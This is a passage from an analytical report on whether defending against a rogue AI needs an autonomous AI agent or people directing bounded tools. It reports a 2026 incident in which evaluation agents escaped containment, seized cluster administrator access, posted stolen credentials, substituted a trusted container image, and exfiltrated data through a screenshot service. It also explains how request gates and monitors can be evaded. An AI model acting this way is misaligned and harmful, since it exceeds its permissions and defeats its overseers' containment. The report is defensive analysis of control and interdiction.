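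The bill has two large gaps as a defence against rogue AI. The first is that a company can shut down only what it controls. If a model has copied its weights to stolen computers, a shutdown order would not stop those copies.

The bill's second gap is its exclusion of incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The red-teaming exclusion arguably stopped applying when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". It also covers only technology that a company makes available to others. The bill may fit the case poorly because the draft is dated 13 July, before either company disclosed the breach.

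At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which a member would have to reintroduce it. Democrats have won control of both chambers for the next Congress. President Trump has threatened to veto their legislation, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few policy areas with support from both parties. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy was planning a separate kill-switch bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Senate then had no timetable for voting on any of its three AI bills.

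### Grades for takedown

Takedown requires *persistence*, but people and fixed rules can supply it. The Emotet botnet came back ten months after police seized its servers, and a dormant copy of a rogue AI could wait longer. A fixed rule can keep an account closed or a network isolated for as long as necessary, and a case file can record which machines still need to be cleaned.

*Open-ended planning* is *not needed* to carry out a shutdown that people have already designed. It is *needed but suppliable by people* to design one, as the botnet operations show. Those teams had weeks or years to prepare, so the second grade is less certain for a target that changes while people plan.

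A defender doesn't need autonomous action when one owner can switch off everything the target uses. When thousands of machines need separate treatment, the defender does need it, but fixed rules can provide it, as in the timed removal of Emotet. The defender may need an AI that can act autonomously if copies of the target have spread through many unfamiliar private networks, take no outside commands and depend on nothing that a provider can cut off. DARPA designed HACCS for similar conditions, but even then defenders might do better to ask internet providers to isolate the infected networks.

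## Whether human decisions can come fast enough

A common argument for putting an AI agent in charge of a defence is that if a target acts within seconds, people who approve each step will always be late, so the AI has to decide for itself. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and Panico, 2018) makes this argument for military networks, where operators may not have easy access to a system and cannot react quickly enough to an attack on it.

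The argument assumes that defenders have to answer each of the target's actions as it happens. Usually they don't, and human direction can work if it meets two conditions:

- *Deadline:* each decision takes effect before the target can escape it.
- *Workload:* the people on duty have time to make all the decisions properly.

To meet the deadline, somebody has to receive the alert, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. An AI agent could speed up most of this, but if a foreign hosting company takes two days to answer a request, saving ten minutes on the decision to send it hardly matters.

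If *r* decisions arrive each hour and each takes *m* minutes, the defender needs at least *r* × *m* ÷ 60 people on duty, and probably more, because decisions tend to arrive in bursts.

A defender may be able to handle the number of decisions but not their urgency, or the reverse. What to do about a hijacked aircraft is a single decision, but someone may have to make it within seconds. A thousand decisions about which old backups to delete may not be urgent, but they could still overwhelm a team of three.

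### Counting decisions instead of actions

According to the Hugging Face count that Schneier quotes, the agents in the July 2026 intrusion took about 17,600 recorded actions in just under 108 hours, or roughly 163 an hour. If an engineer had to spend five minutes responding to each action, Hugging Face would have needed 14 engineers on duty day and night (163 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 13.6). On the busiest day, when the agents took 7,677 actions according to noze, it would have needed 27.

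Hugging Face's investigators later sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups. Making one five-minute decision per group would have required only five engineers, although the groups would have been harder to recognise during the attack.

One decision can also cover far more than one group. Isolating a cluster of servers blocks everything the agents might do through it, including things the defenders have not noticed. Hugging Face's decision to cut internal network access had this effect. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders dealt with 311 repositories, 22 accounts and six pods. These were only three kinds of item, so the responders could decide what to do about each kind and then work through the list.

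The workload therefore depends mainly on how many different responses the target requires, and only indirectly on how fast it acts. People may need to make only one decision about a target that repeats the same trick ten thousand times, but 50 decisions about one that hides each of its 50 copies in a different way.

### How much time defenders have had

The most precise timings come from individual incidents, so they don't show what is typical. Most of the timings below come from the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. The security company Anzenna describes the one-second takeover, and Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes the database theft, which another security company, Sysdig, observed. Both are second-hand accounts from vendors, so they are weaker evidence.

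| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Agents impersonated a shared identity at Hugging Face and gained administrator control of two clusters | Within a second |
| Agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and posted them on their message board (11 July) | 26 minutes |
| An intruder using an AI agent went from the first exploit to stealing a database (May 2026) | Under an hour |
| Agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters (11–12 July) | Under 13 hours |
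| OpenAI went from opening an incident to running a rebuilt Artifactory (5–6 July) | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| OpenAI went from an alert to stopping the first runs (19 July) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's intruders went from their first command to their last recorded action (11–13 July) | 46 hours 7 minutes |

People can decide early enough to prevent a step that is too fast to interrupt. Nobody could have intervened during the one-second takeover, but the agents needed hours to reach the point where it was possible. Isolating the first server soon after the first command would probably have prevented it.

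The deadline also depends on which harm the defender wants to prevent. Hugging Face had 26 minutes to keep the first credentials off the message board. After that it could still cancel the credentials, but it had no similar remedy once the agents had copied private data.

The defenders' times are poor evidence of how quickly a prepared team could respond, because they include delays that had little to do with how fast people can think, such as the missing page at Hugging Face. Even so, five hours would be far too slow against a target that copied itself every 30 to 60 minutes, as AI agents have done in laboratory tests.

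### Deciding in advance

People can meet a very short deadline by making the decision before the incident. Many security teams have "playbooks", sets of responses that software carries out when it recognises a known sign of attack. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, note that playbooks already isolate machines or reinstall their software without human involvement.

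Gruetzemacher describes circuit breakers that apply the same idea on a larger scale. Within one organisation, they include automatic off switches and limits on how fast AI systems can make decisions. A government could prepare to divide its national network into sections, and several governments could agree beforehand on how to disconnect systems that cross their borders. If a rogue AI compromises a breaker, the system should disconnect by default.

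Gruetzemacher generally excludes the largest shutdowns, such as cutting off power supplies, from automatic control because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. An automatic breaker that trips only at an extreme threshold might still be appropriate if the rogue AI had already left people unable to respond.

Under a new OpenAI rule, staff have 30 minutes to assess a severe alert from the company's monitors, which page responders at any hour. If the responders cannot establish in that time that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

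The new rule changes what happens when people are unsure. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the rule, they would have needed proof of a false alarm to do so. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the 12:03 alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43.

However, OpenAI aims for the monitors that read its models' reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, so the total delay before a pause might be up to an hour. That would still have been soon enough on 19 July, but perhaps not against an intruder as fast as the one in May.

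Playbooks, circuit breakers and automatic termination are authorised in advance, so a defending AI needs enough persistence to keep watching for a trigger, but no open-ended planning. When a responder pauses an evaluation under the 30-minute rule, the defending AI does not need to act.

The rule "Pause anything you cannot explain" also applies to behaviour nobody has seen before, as long as something raises an alert, which partly answers the objection that fixed rules cover only attacks somebody foresaw. It works well for an evaluation, which can stay paused until Monday, but a hospital could not apply it to the network that runs its intensive care unit.

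### False alarms and deliberate triggering

Automatic isolation can do more harm than good if most alerts are false. Suppose that an alert has a probability *p* of being real, that isolating a machine prevents harm *L* if it is, and that isolating a machine needlessly does harm *C*. Isolation is worthwhile on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

In the earlier detection example, only nine of 1,009 alerts were real. Isolating a machine after every alert would be worthwhile only if each correct isolation prevented more than about 111 times as much harm as each mistaken one caused. After a second, independent check, there were about eight real alerts for every false one, so a correct isolation had to prevent only about an eighth as much harm as a mistaken one caused. A defender could therefore isolate a spare test machine on weak evidence, but would want much stronger evidence before isolating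 the server that handles payroll.

A rogue AI that learns what triggers a rule could also use that rule against the defender. In the haulage case, the supplier might suspend any account whose spending rises tenfold. Anything with the stolen password could then rent enough machines to trigger the suspension and stop the supplier from operating for the day. It could also trigger the rule repeatedly until the staff tired of the interruptions and turned the rule off.

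The supplier could reduce this risk by suspending only the new machines. It could also let the rule isolate at most five machines an hour before calling an engineer, and make each isolation expire unless somebody renewed it. But an adversary could use up the limit with decoys or wait for an isolation to expire, so isolations should not expire automatically in that case.

### When nobody can reach the machine

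The case for a defending agent is stronger when people cannot communicate with the machine under attack. A NATO research project that ran from 2016 to 2020 designed an agent for this situation. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. The agent would run on the system it defends, such as the computers in a vehicle. It would observe the system, plan several responses, weigh their risks, carry one out and learn from the result. It would therefore need persistence, open-ended planning and autonomous action.

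Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, argues that cyber defense needs autonomy. There are too few human experts to defend every system. Sophisticated malware may cut or fake the communications between a system and its remote monitoring centre. If a criminal takes control of a moving car or a plane in flight, the defender may have to respond within seconds or less.

However, Kott also says that when there is no time to reason, the agent may have to use simple "condition-action" rules. These actions are pre-authorised, so the shortest deadlines favour fixed rules over planning. The agent has an advantage when it has time to plan but cannot reach a person, and no existing rule fits. Lost communications are more likely to create these situations than short deadlines are, because they can last for hours.

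A fixed rule may be enough even then. A server that loses contact with its monitoring centre for a minute could disconnect itself from every other network, provided that the rogue AI cannot alter the mechanism that does this. The rogue AI could trigger the rule by jamming the connection, but that would only leave the server idle, whereas a plane cannot safely switch itself off in the air. Kott's argument is therefore convincing for vehicles and weapons that have to keep working during an attack. It is less convincing for data centres, where a rogue AI would most likely run and which usually have staff on site.

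Kott acknowledges that nothing can guarantee the agent will not break the computer it defends. The agent would also have to hide from malware and protect itself, and those abilities could make it hard for its owners to stop if it malfunctioned. But the design would let it copy itself only to friendly machines under specified conditions, and in exceptional cases it might contact a human controller, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself.

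Kott doubts that live human intervention would make the agent safer, and compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car. The passenger has had little recent practice and may be less alert than the software. Kott would instead have people set the agent's goals and limits, test it beforehand and adjust it afterwards. These controls are useful, but they don't meet this report's definition of human direction, because nobody approves the consequential steps.

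### What the CAGE Challenges measured

Most of the evidence on autonomous cyber defence comes from simulators, and the best-known tests are the CAGE Challenges. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, runs these competitions. Entrants submit software, often trained with reinforcement learning, that defends a simulated network and loses points when an attacker does damage or users lose service.

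In the first challenge, the winner faced each attacker in 1,000 simulated episodes of each length. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in 100-step episodes, the winner lost an average of 8.09 points to one active attacker and 4.58 to the other. A defender loses 10 points for every step that the operational server is compromised, so the winner nearly always kept that server safe.

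But the winner's developers had trained it against the opponents it would face. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes one policy trained against each of the two active attackers and a third that chose between those policies. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) reports that a similar layered approach did best in the second challenge. A review, *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), cautions that the training environment contained few kinds of attack.

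The fourth challenge uses a larger network and a team of defending agents. Rice and colleagues tested the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against an attacker with different priorities. The new attacker had the same actions available, but it took over machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. Average losses rose about sixfold, from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL Expert. Some of the increase reflects a more destructive attacker rather than worse defending, but the results still show that a good score against one attacker is little evidence of how a defender will do against another.

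By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6 per cent of the machines it restored needed restoring. The simulator deducts a point for every restoration, needed or not, and these deductions made up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's losses against the standard attacker.

Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator discards any order that arrives while an agent is still carrying out its previous one, and gives no error message. Holding orders until the agent was free improved a scripted supervisor's results against the more destructive attacker by 172.7 points with KEEP and 316.3 with H-MARL Expert. A real system might handle orders differently, but its human supervisors would still have to check that an override had taken effect.

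Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned how to respond through reinforcement learning.

### Language models as defenders

Language models can defend a network without special training, but early ones did it slowly and badly. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested them in the fourth CAGE Challenge for two episodes of 500 steps. A team of agents running OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model scored worse than a team running KEEP and took about 104 times as long (4,704.6 seconds compared with 45.2). The whole team still took less than five seconds per step, much faster than people could review the same information. Two episodes are too few for a precise comparison, and the models are now old.

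*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) reports a newer experiment with much better results, run on simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. Every five steps, a planner chose which section of the network to defend. At each step, an executor placed a decoy there, isolated a machine or did nothing.

When Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, did both jobs, the attacker moved between machines in only about 1 per cent of steps and did almost no damage. This held on all three networks without retraining, whereas the researchers had to retrain the reinforcement-learning defenders for each one. Replacing only the planner with a language model helped little on the larger networks. Smaller models and some that specialised in cybersecurity also did worse as the network grew.

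The attacker followed a fixed script, from scanning the network to disrupting a server, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do against one that adapts. The attacker's low success also doesn't show how much legitimate work the defence interrupted, although the scoring did penalise isolating a clean machine.

The model acted without approval, but people had listed the three measures it could choose from, and the simulator kept the alert records it relied on. Doppalapudi and colleagues' results therefore support letting a model choose quickly among approved measures, which requires much less agency than hunting a rogue AI across unfamiliar networks. The results don't show that people need to give up that choice, because the experiment did not include a team of people directing tools.

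### Approval in name only

A defender can appear to meet both conditions because somebody clicks "approve" on time. If one engineer had to approve a response to each of the 163 actions an hour in July 2026, they would have 22 seconds for each approval, and 11 on the busiest day, which is too little time to do more than rubber-stamp the responses.

Kott's comparison with the self-driving car suggests that this could happen even at a slower pace, since people who rarely have to intervene get out of practice and become less attentive. Counting how many requests an engineer refuses is a rough way to check for it. If KEEP had to ask before restoring a machine and remained as inaccurate as in the simulation, about 54 of every 100 requests would be unnecessary. An engineer who refused only five of the 100 would be approving at least 49 unnecessary restorations. When nobody knows the true error rate,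 a manager can mix a few deliberately wrong proposals into a drill and count how many the engineer catches.

Asking people fewer questions gives them more time for each. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary tests on records of the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The reviewer can be a bounded tool, but people won't be asked about the dangerous actions it misses.

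People can also approve actions in batches and check a sample. Suppose a tool proposes deleting 311 repositories, 16 of them by mistake. An engineer who inspects 20 at random has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, and inspecting 60 raises that to about 97 per cent. At a minute each, the larger sample takes an hour. If the deadline is shorter than that, the engineer could first disable all 311 repositories, which is reversible, and inspect the sample before deleting anything.

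## Does only interdiction force the defender to be an agent?

The claim that only interdiction forces a defender to use an AI agent has three premises:

1. At least one stage of interdiction needs persistence, open-ended planning and autonomous action together.
2. People directing bounded tools cannot supply all three well enough or soon enough, so the AI itself must have them.
3. No other form of defence needs an AI with all three.

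Every form of defence, whether interdiction, prevention, protection or recovery, requires somebody to plan and persist. The question for each is whether the defending AI must be able to do this.

On the analysis so far, interdiction requires the defender to be an agent only in extreme cases, such as tracking a target that finds a new kind of hiding place every few minutes. Several writers give reasons to think defenders will need an agent, or at least a very powerful AI, more often.

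### Vermin and hunters

Besides the hunter/killer AI, Vermeer considers "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs.

Vermeer credits the idea of vermin to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. The idea is to treat the world's computers as an ecosystem that the rogue AI is taking over, and to introduce a pest that competes with it. Vermin would work much like software that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, except that their calculations would be useless. They would have to break into computers and stay there, and modify themselves quickly enough to survive on new kinds of machine while the rogue AI tried to remove them. Ideally, people could switch them off afterwards, but Vermeer treats the off switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

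Vermin would persist and act without approval, but they might not need to plan. They would not have to locate the rogue AI either, because they would compete with anything that used the same processors, taking computing power from hospitals and banks as readily as from the rogue AI. They might therefore not qualify as AI agents as defined here, yet they would be harder to control than many agents. So a defender who wants to stay in control can't just choose the system with the fewest agentic capacities.

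A hunter would need all three, and the independence that lets it compete with its target may also put it beyond human control. Vermeer hopes that whole data centres could make up for tighter constraints, but this depends on capability being determined in practice by computing power. If it is, the same data centres would also strengthen bounded tools, which analysts could use to check thousands of possible hiding places at once. The computing advantage is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a hunter.

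Like the hunter, vermin would not wait for a request or stop after returning a result, so they are not bounded tools, even though Vermeer classes them as tool AI too.

A hunter that spreads through networks needs those networks to keep working. Vermeer suggests sending in the hunter AI first and shutting down the internet afterwards to limit whatever survives. Gruetzemacher would contain the rogue AI before trying to eliminate it. The order matters because the target can also use any network left running for the hunter. Cutting the network first stops the hunter from spreading, but gives people more time to work without a hunter.

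The case for a hunter also depends on Vermeer's assumption that the United States must act alone and at short notice. Vermeer concludes that planning with other countries before a crisis could make other options available, including rapid local and national responses. So the paper is better evidence that an unprepared defender might need a hunter than that every defender would.

### Whether agents are simply better

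*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives a more general reason to expect agents to outperform tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions. It should therefore do at least as well as a tool, and better where acting helps.

Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI better at reasoning, because it can choose which data to examine and how long to spend on a problem. For example, an experiment that adapts to results as they arrive can often stop with a fraction of the data that a fixed design would require.

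Choosing each step based on the last one's result does not always help, though. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 machines is running a rogue AI, and a test can show whether any machine in a chosen group is sending requests to a language model. An engineer could find the rogue AI in ten tests by testing half of the machines, then half of whichever group contains it, and so on.

The engineer also needs ten tests if they are all written in advance. The engineer numbers the machines from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which requires ten digits. The first test covers every machine whose first digit is 1, the second covers every machine whose second digit is 1, and so on. The target's number has a 1 in each position where the test is positive and a 0 everywhere else, so the ten results give the target's number. Because no test depends on the result of another, the engineer can run them all at once, before the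 target has much time to move.

With two infected machines, the fixed list may fail, because several pairs of machines could produce the same ten results. Adapting to each result helps, but the defender can do this by repeated halving, a simple rule that needs no open-ended planning. Gwern's argument is more persuasive when nobody knows a good rule, as in improvised tracking.

Even then, the argument depends on the agent having had enough data to learn when not to act. An agent that hunts rogue AIs across the internet would have few real cases to learn from, and its mistakes could damage other people's systems. Gwern also compares the best agent with the best tool, whereas a defender only needs a method that works. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't need the best plan in practice, because several will be good enough. People choosing between plans suggested by a tool don't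 need the best one either.

### When people make the defence worse

A defender might have enough time for human approval and still do better without it. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, players chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

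If a defending AI became that much better than its supervisors, their decisions could weaken the defence even if they had plenty of time to make them. This is a more serious objection to human direction than the slowness of humans, because advance planning and extra staff would not solve it.

But chess has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. An engineer who refuses to wipe a server may know that a hospital depends on it, which the AI may not know. People also supply legal permission, which an AI can't replace by making better decisions. Removing people also has dangers. Gwern cites the American trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, to show how hard it can be for people to intervene in a process designed to run without them.

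*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a way to use very capable AI without giving it overall control. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, which a definition on the forum LessWrong describes as delivering bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Some services could be agents with specific tasks, but no single agent would need to run everything.

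Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. Speed matters so much in tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile, that competition will push people to hand them to AI. Strategic decisions are usually less urgent, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. A strategy can still include very fast responses. For example, planners have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for immediate counterstrikes.

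In interdiction, officials could decide in advance which networks the software may isolate and which machines it may wipe, then let it choose the order. That software might be a limited agent, but it would have far less freedom than Vermeer's hunter. Drexler's account therefore weakens the case for an AI that runs the whole operation more than it weakens the case for using any agent at all.

Drexler's argument is less convincing for decisions that are both strategic and urgent. He suggests that an official could scan a menu of options and make a quick gut choice, which is hard to distinguish from rubber-stamping. He thinks well-advised decision makers would rarely face surprises that require such quick choices, but an adversarial AI might create them on purpose.

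The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose could help prepare the list of possible responses by estimating how likely each is to remove every copy of the rogue AI. People would then choose among them. Bengio and colleagues want these estimates to become more reliable as the system gets more computing power, so that a defender's data centres would make it safer rather than more dangerous. But their mathematical guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computing power, which a real system would have to approximate.

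Even a bounded tool may recommend using an agent when asked for a plan. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI may be the most capable resource its controller has. If the controller asks for the best plan that uses the available resources, that plan may be to let the AI carry out the work. The AI could suggest this without a hidden motive. A defender can also ask for the best plan that uses only people and approved rules. Comparing the two plans would give a rough idea of what the defender loses by not using an agent.

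Developers may also find it hard to build a capable AI that is only a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. So a defender might buy what looks like a tool and find that it takes initiative.

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging evidence that developers can make an agent better behaved, but it doesn't show that they can turn one into a tool.

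### Whether a weak AI could be enough

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop other people from building a dangerous one. He expects five others to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer. He concludes that someone must use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act" that stops all of them.

The essay's example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. Yudkowsky does not recommend doing this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. The other developers are about as capable as the people trying to stop them, so an AI that succeeded would have to do things its operators could not work out for themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that "There are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that such an AI could not be safe merely because it was weak.

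A pivotal act is mainly *prevention*, because it has to stop every future dangerous AI, whereas interdiction has to stop one that is already active. If Yudkowsky is right, prevention may need a powerful AI that acts in the world. That would contradict the premise that only interdiction needs an agent, but it would not show that interdiction needs one.

Yudkowsky allows that completely halting progress in both AI hardware and software worldwide would remove the time limit. Governments could try to do that through treaties and inspections, without an AI agent, although Yudkowsky plainly doubts that they would. So the essay gives a reason to think that prevention may sometimes need an agent, but doesn't prove it.

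Yudkowsky also challenges the idea that bounded tools are safe. He suggests in the essay that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape their control even if it could only produce outputs for them to read. A defender facing a superintelligent target might need help from an AI at that level, and limiting that AI to answering questions might give little protection. This problem would affect any form of defence that relied on such an AI.

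### Protection that doesn't depend on outsmarting the attacker

Much prevention and protection needs no agent. Gruetzemacher recommends defences based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get round. They include hardware that makes autonomous machines require cryptographic authorisation, and physical controls that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly. Once in place, these controls do not require the defender to guess the attacker's next move. However, designers can make mistakes, and cryptography protects a system only while the underlying mathematics holds.

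*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to protect critical infrastructure in this way. It points out that stopping a superintelligence when it tries to do harm would also work against one controlled by a criminal or a state. A defender could therefore benefit from this protection without attributing the attack.

These examples show that many other defences work without agents. But the premise is that *no* other form of defence needs one, so testing it requires harder cases.

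### Finding and fixing flaws

In August 2025, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. Each task cost about $152 on average.

The competition's rules required the systems to run unaided, and the systems submitted their fixes to judges instead of installing them on computers in use. Outside a competition, people can check the fixes first. For example, CodeMender, which Google DeepMind introduced in October 2025, investigates flaws, writes fixes and tests them, but at its launch people reviewed every fix before sending it to the project that maintained the software. It had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by then. CodeMender does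 some open-ended planning, but people decide whether to change the software.

Reviewing fixes can become a bottleneck. If a system produces 500 fixes a week and each takes half an hour to review, the company needs 250 hours of review a week, or about seven full-time reviewers. That may be expensive, but it does not force a large company to let the AI install its own fixes.

A harder case is an attacker that starts exploiting each new flaw within minutes. A fixed rule could switch off the vulnerable feature until somebody has reviewed a fix, but a hospital may be unable to switch off the network in its intensive care unit. The defending AI might have to write a fix and install it immediately, because nobody could specify the fix in advance or approve it in time. If the attacker kept finding new flaws, the AI would also have to keep track of what it had already changed, and it would then need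 all three capacities.

That would be protection, because the AI would be keeping the hospital's own systems working without finding the attacker or stopping it from running. Kott gives a similar example of a plane that loses contact with its operators during a cyberattack. The defending AI might remove hostile software from the plane, which would be small-scale interdiction if that software were a rogue AI. But it would also have to keep the plane's controls working, even if the attacker were running somewhere else.

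These cases are rare, and nobody has shown that an AI agent would handle them well, but they make it hard to defend the claim that only interdiction could need an agent. As in the hardest cases of pursuit, the situation changes too fast for people, no existing rule fits, and the defender cannot safely shut everything down.

### Attacking your own systems

OpenAI wants organisations to continuously run autonomous red teams that try to break a system's *invariants*, which are conditions that should always hold, such as "no test environment can reach the internet". One check is not enough, because systems change quickly and several harmless-looking changes can combine to create a security gap.

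If a company makes 200 changes a day, 19,900 pairs of changes might interact (200 × 199 ÷ 2). People can't examine every pair, but a bounded tool can check whether each stated invariant still holds after every change. The tool may miss an attack that nobody has thought to test for. Finding that kind of attack takes open-ended planning, which is the main reason to use an agent.

People can also do that planning, as security teams did long before they had AI agents. OpenAI began with its existing security and red-team processes and is still working towards more autonomous testing. An agent could probably test far more routes, and a defender facing attacking agents may fall behind without one. But the defender could also reduce the number of routes, for example by removing unnecessary network connections.

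Red-team agents also create risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were already looking for flaws and exploiting them in an environment that was supposed to contain the agents. A defender who continuously runs similar agents needs strong containment, especially if the agents work on live systems instead of an isolated copy. A company that cannot contain its red-team agents may be safer with less frequent tests supervised by people.

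### Rebuilding while the attacker is still inside

Recovery is harder if the attacker can interfere with it. The version of Artifactory that OpenAI rebuilt in early July blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on its first day, but agents got past it less than 47 hours after it came online.

A few days later, agents made Artifactory save their own container image (a template for starting new containers) under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but the tampering shows how defenders could reinstall an attacker while trying to remove it.

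A fixed check can prevent this kind of substitution. Before the attack, the defender records a cryptographic fingerprint of each trusted image and stores it somewhere the attacker cannot reach. During the rebuild, software checks each image against its fingerprint and rejects any that do not match. People still have to work out what to rebuild first, because a clean machine helps little if it trusts a compromised store or accepts a stolen key.

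An agent might rebuild systems faster, but defenders can often slow the attacker down instead, as OpenAI did on 20 July by cutting outgoing connections. Recovery needs an agent only when the defender has to repair a system while leaving it connected and in use, as at the hospital.

### Screening requests at a gate

A gate is software that allows or refuses each request it receives. It can help prevent an AI from going rogue, or protect a service from one that already has. A bounded tool seems well suited to this screening, because each request needs only a yes or a no.

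Attackers can disguise what a request is for. In July 2026, some agents wrote a web page containing a program and packed the whole page into a very long web address. They asked a public screenshot service to open the address. The service's browser ran the program, which fetched data and displayed it on the page, and the agents read the data from the screenshot. A gate that judged only the first request might have classified it as a harmless request for a screenshot.

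A simple rule that allowed connections only to a short list of approved addresses could have blocked the request without analyzing it. The rule would also have blocked legitimate work that required other sites. A defender who can't accept that loss needs a more capable screening tool, but the tool doesn't need to pursue a goal.

What happens after the gate catches something can matter more than how clever it is. Suppose an attack takes five dangerous steps, and the gate catches each dangerous request 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If it only refuses the request, the attacker can try again. With 20 attempts at each step, the chance of completing the attack is:

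(1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.52

If the gate instead ends the attacker's run as soon as it catches a dangerous request, the attacker must get all five requests through on the first try, which has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Even across 1,200 separate runs, the chance of at least one success would be only about 1.2 per cent.

This advantage depends on keeping the runs separate. If one run can steal a password and leave it for the next, each run only has to get one more step past the gate. A series of 1,200 runs would then almost certainly complete the attack. The July agents shared passwords this way, through their message boards. The defender therefore has to close shared storage as well as end the runs, and fixed rules can do both.

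Some attackers may also split a harmful task into many requests that each look innocent. The gate then needs a record of earlier requests, which an ordinary database can supply. A very intelligent model can improve screening, but none of these problems requires the model to choose its own actions.

### Three meanings of "forces"

Whether interdiction "forces" a defender to use an AI agent depends on what the word means:

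| Meaning of "forces" | Interdiction | Other forms of defence |
|---|---|---|
| The defence is impossible without an agent | No | No |
| The defender needs an agent to beat a particular opponent | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| An agent is cheaper than people directing tools | Probably often | Probably often |

Interdiction does not force the defender to be an AI agent if "force" means logically require. One counterexample is enough to show this, and there was one in July 2026, when people with bounded tools and fixed rules stopped OpenAI's agents.

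The claim is more plausible when the target changes its methods within minutes and spreads through networks that nobody can isolate, because stopping it may require an agent. No known rogue AI has been that difficult to stop, but experiments with self-copying models make the possibility worth taking seriously. Interdiction still isn't the only such case, because protecting a hospital or an aircraft from an equally fast attacker could also require an agent.

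Many defenders will probably use agents well before they need them, because agents are cheaper. If a company investigates 10,000 alerts a year, and each costs £60 with an analyst but £5 with an agent, the agent saves £550,000 a year. An agent that saves this much but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster is worth using, on average, only if the disaster would cost less than £55 million.

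The company may not bear the whole loss, though. If it would pay only a tenth, the agent would still save it money on average as long as the disaster's total cost was no more than £550 million. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, and see global coordination as the only solution. Security companies that compete on price and speed face a similar pressure. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

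Interdiction still differs from the other forms of defence. A company that protects its own network can often make an agent unnecessary by removing connections, preparing backups or designing services that can stop safely, but a defender chasing a rogue AI across strangers' machines has much less chance to change them. Governments and network owners can narrow that difference by agreeing on who may isolate which networks, but they have to do so before the rogue AI starts to spread.
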